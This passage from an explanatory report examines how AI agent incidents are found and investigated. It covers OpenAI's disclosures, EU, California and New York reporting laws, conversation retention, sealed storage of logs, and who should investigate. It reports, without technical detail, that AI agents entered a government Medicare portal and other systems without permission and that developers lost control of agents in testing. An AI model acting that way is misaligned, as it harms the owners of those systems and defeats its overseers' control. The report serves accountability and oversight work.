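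A company could estimate how many incidents its search misses by checking the results against incidents that outsiders found independently. If outsiders identified 40 affected websites and the company had already found 30 of them, its search would seem to catch about 75% of incidents of that kind. The company would have to finalize its own list before seeing the outsiders' list, and the estimate wouldn't cover incidents that left no public trace.

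OpenAI also probably knows of more cases than it has published. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 cases public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a summary of an NBC report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. The two counts may use different definitions, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. But an estimate of how often such incidents happen would probably be too low if it relied only on published cases.

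OpenAI chooses what to publish under a framework it announced on 16 September. AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) explains that the framework covers development, testing and deployment, and that incidents can qualify even if they harmed no one. The terms are broad, but an analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* noted that the process is internal and voluntary.

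### What the law requires

The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York require reports of some incidents, but they probably would not have required one about the Medicare portal.

| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Does it reach internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days after learning of a serious incident | Generally not before release |
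| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | "Without undue delay" | Probably not for a model kept entirely in-house |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | Yes, but few incidents qualify |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Yes, with similar limits |

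The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring and those in certain regulated products. The online shop's refund agent would probably not qualify, so its contractors could delete their logs sooner.

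Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to national authorities. The provider has ten days if someone has died, and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. But these duties are not yet fully in force. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

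Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 requires their providers to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. But Article 2 excludes from the Act research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI might argue that this exclusion covers the Medicare agent because its model was experimental. A regulator might reply that an agent on the live internet was already operating in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing in terms of planned trials of AI systems, and an unplanned break-in doesn't fit that definition very well.

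California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, whether or not the models are on sale. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

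The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, though. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reading health statistics without permission would meet neither condition. If the Medicare breach had qualified, the law would have required OpenAI to report it to California by 26 August, but not to tell Services Australia.

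New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, sets a shorter deadline but doesn't close this gap either. Other laws on computer intrusions or personal data may require a company to tell the victim, but the Medicare case involved no known personal data. A rule written for such cases could require a developer whose agent enters an outside system without permission to warn the system's owner within days, whether or not anyone was harmed.

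### How long providers keep conversations

Most providers delete customers' data much sooner than an investigator would like. Their published policies in late 2025 were roughly as follows:

| Provider | Standard periods |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT chats stay until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; API inputs and outputs usually stay for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Consumer data stays in back-end systems for up to 30 days after deletion, or up to five years if the user allows training |
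| Google | Gemini activity stays for 18 months by default, and conversations that people have reviewed for up to three years |

Exceptions for legal claims and suspected abuse can lengthen these periods. Business customers can negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store the content of a request after processing it. The customer may keep its own log, but then it controls the only complete copy. If it runs an agent such as OpenClaw, which deletes its local runtime logs after a day, much of the evidence may no longer exist at either company.

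Suppose a customer's agent had broken into the Medicare portal on 18 June. A provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted the exchange by 18 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI discovered the real breach. A provider with a six-month limit would have kept it until December.

A court can override these limits. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. The order also covered API data, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero retention. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, and OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January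 2026.

The newspaper wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and wasn't particularly interested in most of the people whose conversations it sought. Removing names protects those people only partly, since someone who describes an unusual illness, job and home town may still be identifiable.

### Keeping evidence without opening it

The case for keeping more records is strongest when nobody notices a problem at the time. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Users seemed unable to notice some of these violations. Nobody would have asked OpenAI to preserve the conversations containing them, so access on request, which Ezell and colleagues recommend, helps only if the provider has kept them anyway.

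The argument for keeping fewer records is that any stored conversation can leak, and staff, litigants and governments can demand or misuse it. People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' secrets. Most of these conversations will never help an investigator, and a leak would harm people who had nothing to do with the incident under investigation.

This conflict is much weaker for the cases OpenAI has published, most of which come from its own training and tests. The records of those runs contain few customer secrets, so the company could keep them for years with little risk to privacy. But they can contain material that agents took from outsiders, such as passwords and non-public files. OpenAI could store that material separately and let its owners request deletion once the investigation ends.

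For customers' data, sealed storage would let a provider keep a record without routinely reading it. The provider encrypts the log and divides the key between three parties, for example itself, an auditor and a privacy regulator, so that any two can open it but no one party can. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this with points on a line:

$$f(x) = (s + ax) \bmod p$$

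Here $s$ is the secret key, $a$ is a random number and $p$ is a prime number. The parties receive $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$. With $s=7$, $a=3$ and $p=11$, their shares are 10, 2 and 5. Real keys are far larger. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but one share alone is equally compatible with every possible key. When the retention period ends, destroying two of the shares makes the log unreadable.

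Sealed storage works well when someone already knows which records to request, but badly for a search like OpenAI's, which found the Medicare breach by looking through runs that nobody had reported. A partial solution is to let software search the data inside the sealed store and flag only the records likely to show an incident, which two of the parties could then agree to open. The provider also handles the text before encrypting it, so people still have to trust the provider not to keep another copy.

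Public conversations can replace private logs for some purposes. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write new final replies. One of them, GPT-5 Thinking, also checked the replies for 19 kinds of problem, and OpenAI compared how often these appeared with the rates in real use. This kind of test could help estimate how often a model misbehaves without exposing current users' chats. It can't reconstruct a particular incident, and OpenAI notes that older public conversations may miss failures in current traffic.

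### Who should investigate

Developers, outside researchers and governments have each investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026, with different advantages:

| Investigator | Access | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best access to its own prompts, transcripts and training data | Can start at once, but took 54 days to find the Medicare breach | Judges its own conduct and decides what to publish |
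| Independent researchers | Whatever the developer agrees to share | About a month for the Hugging Face report | May need the developer's goodwill for future access |
| Government | Its own systems, and power to demand other records | Five days to confirm the portal's vulnerability, longer for a legal case | May want to protect its own agencies |

Only the developer can search billions of runs quickly, so it has to do the first search. But it shouldn't be the only one to decide whether that search was thorough. At Hugging Face, METR and its partner worked under OpenAI's limits on scope and publication, yet they used a random sample of messages to show that the first set of transcripts was inadequate. An outside team could check the retrospective review in a similar way if it could choose the sample itself.

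Such work also depends on employees who explain the records to outsiders. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*). Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. The three feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from working with outsiders.

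According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it remained committed to outside evaluators. Neither side has published the messages in question, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Written rules about what staff may share with an investigator would reduce the risk of such disputes and protect both confidential data and the people who answer questions.

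Governments don't need the developer's goodwill, but they have their own interests. Australia's inquiry has to examine why the government's own security agencies failed to detect the breach. In the released messages, staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

Legal power does not guarantee quick access, either. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organisations, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand misaligned activity and has worked constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case proceeds, the state can ask a judge to order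 OpenAI to produce the incident records, and the two sides may then argue about how much of them the public can see.
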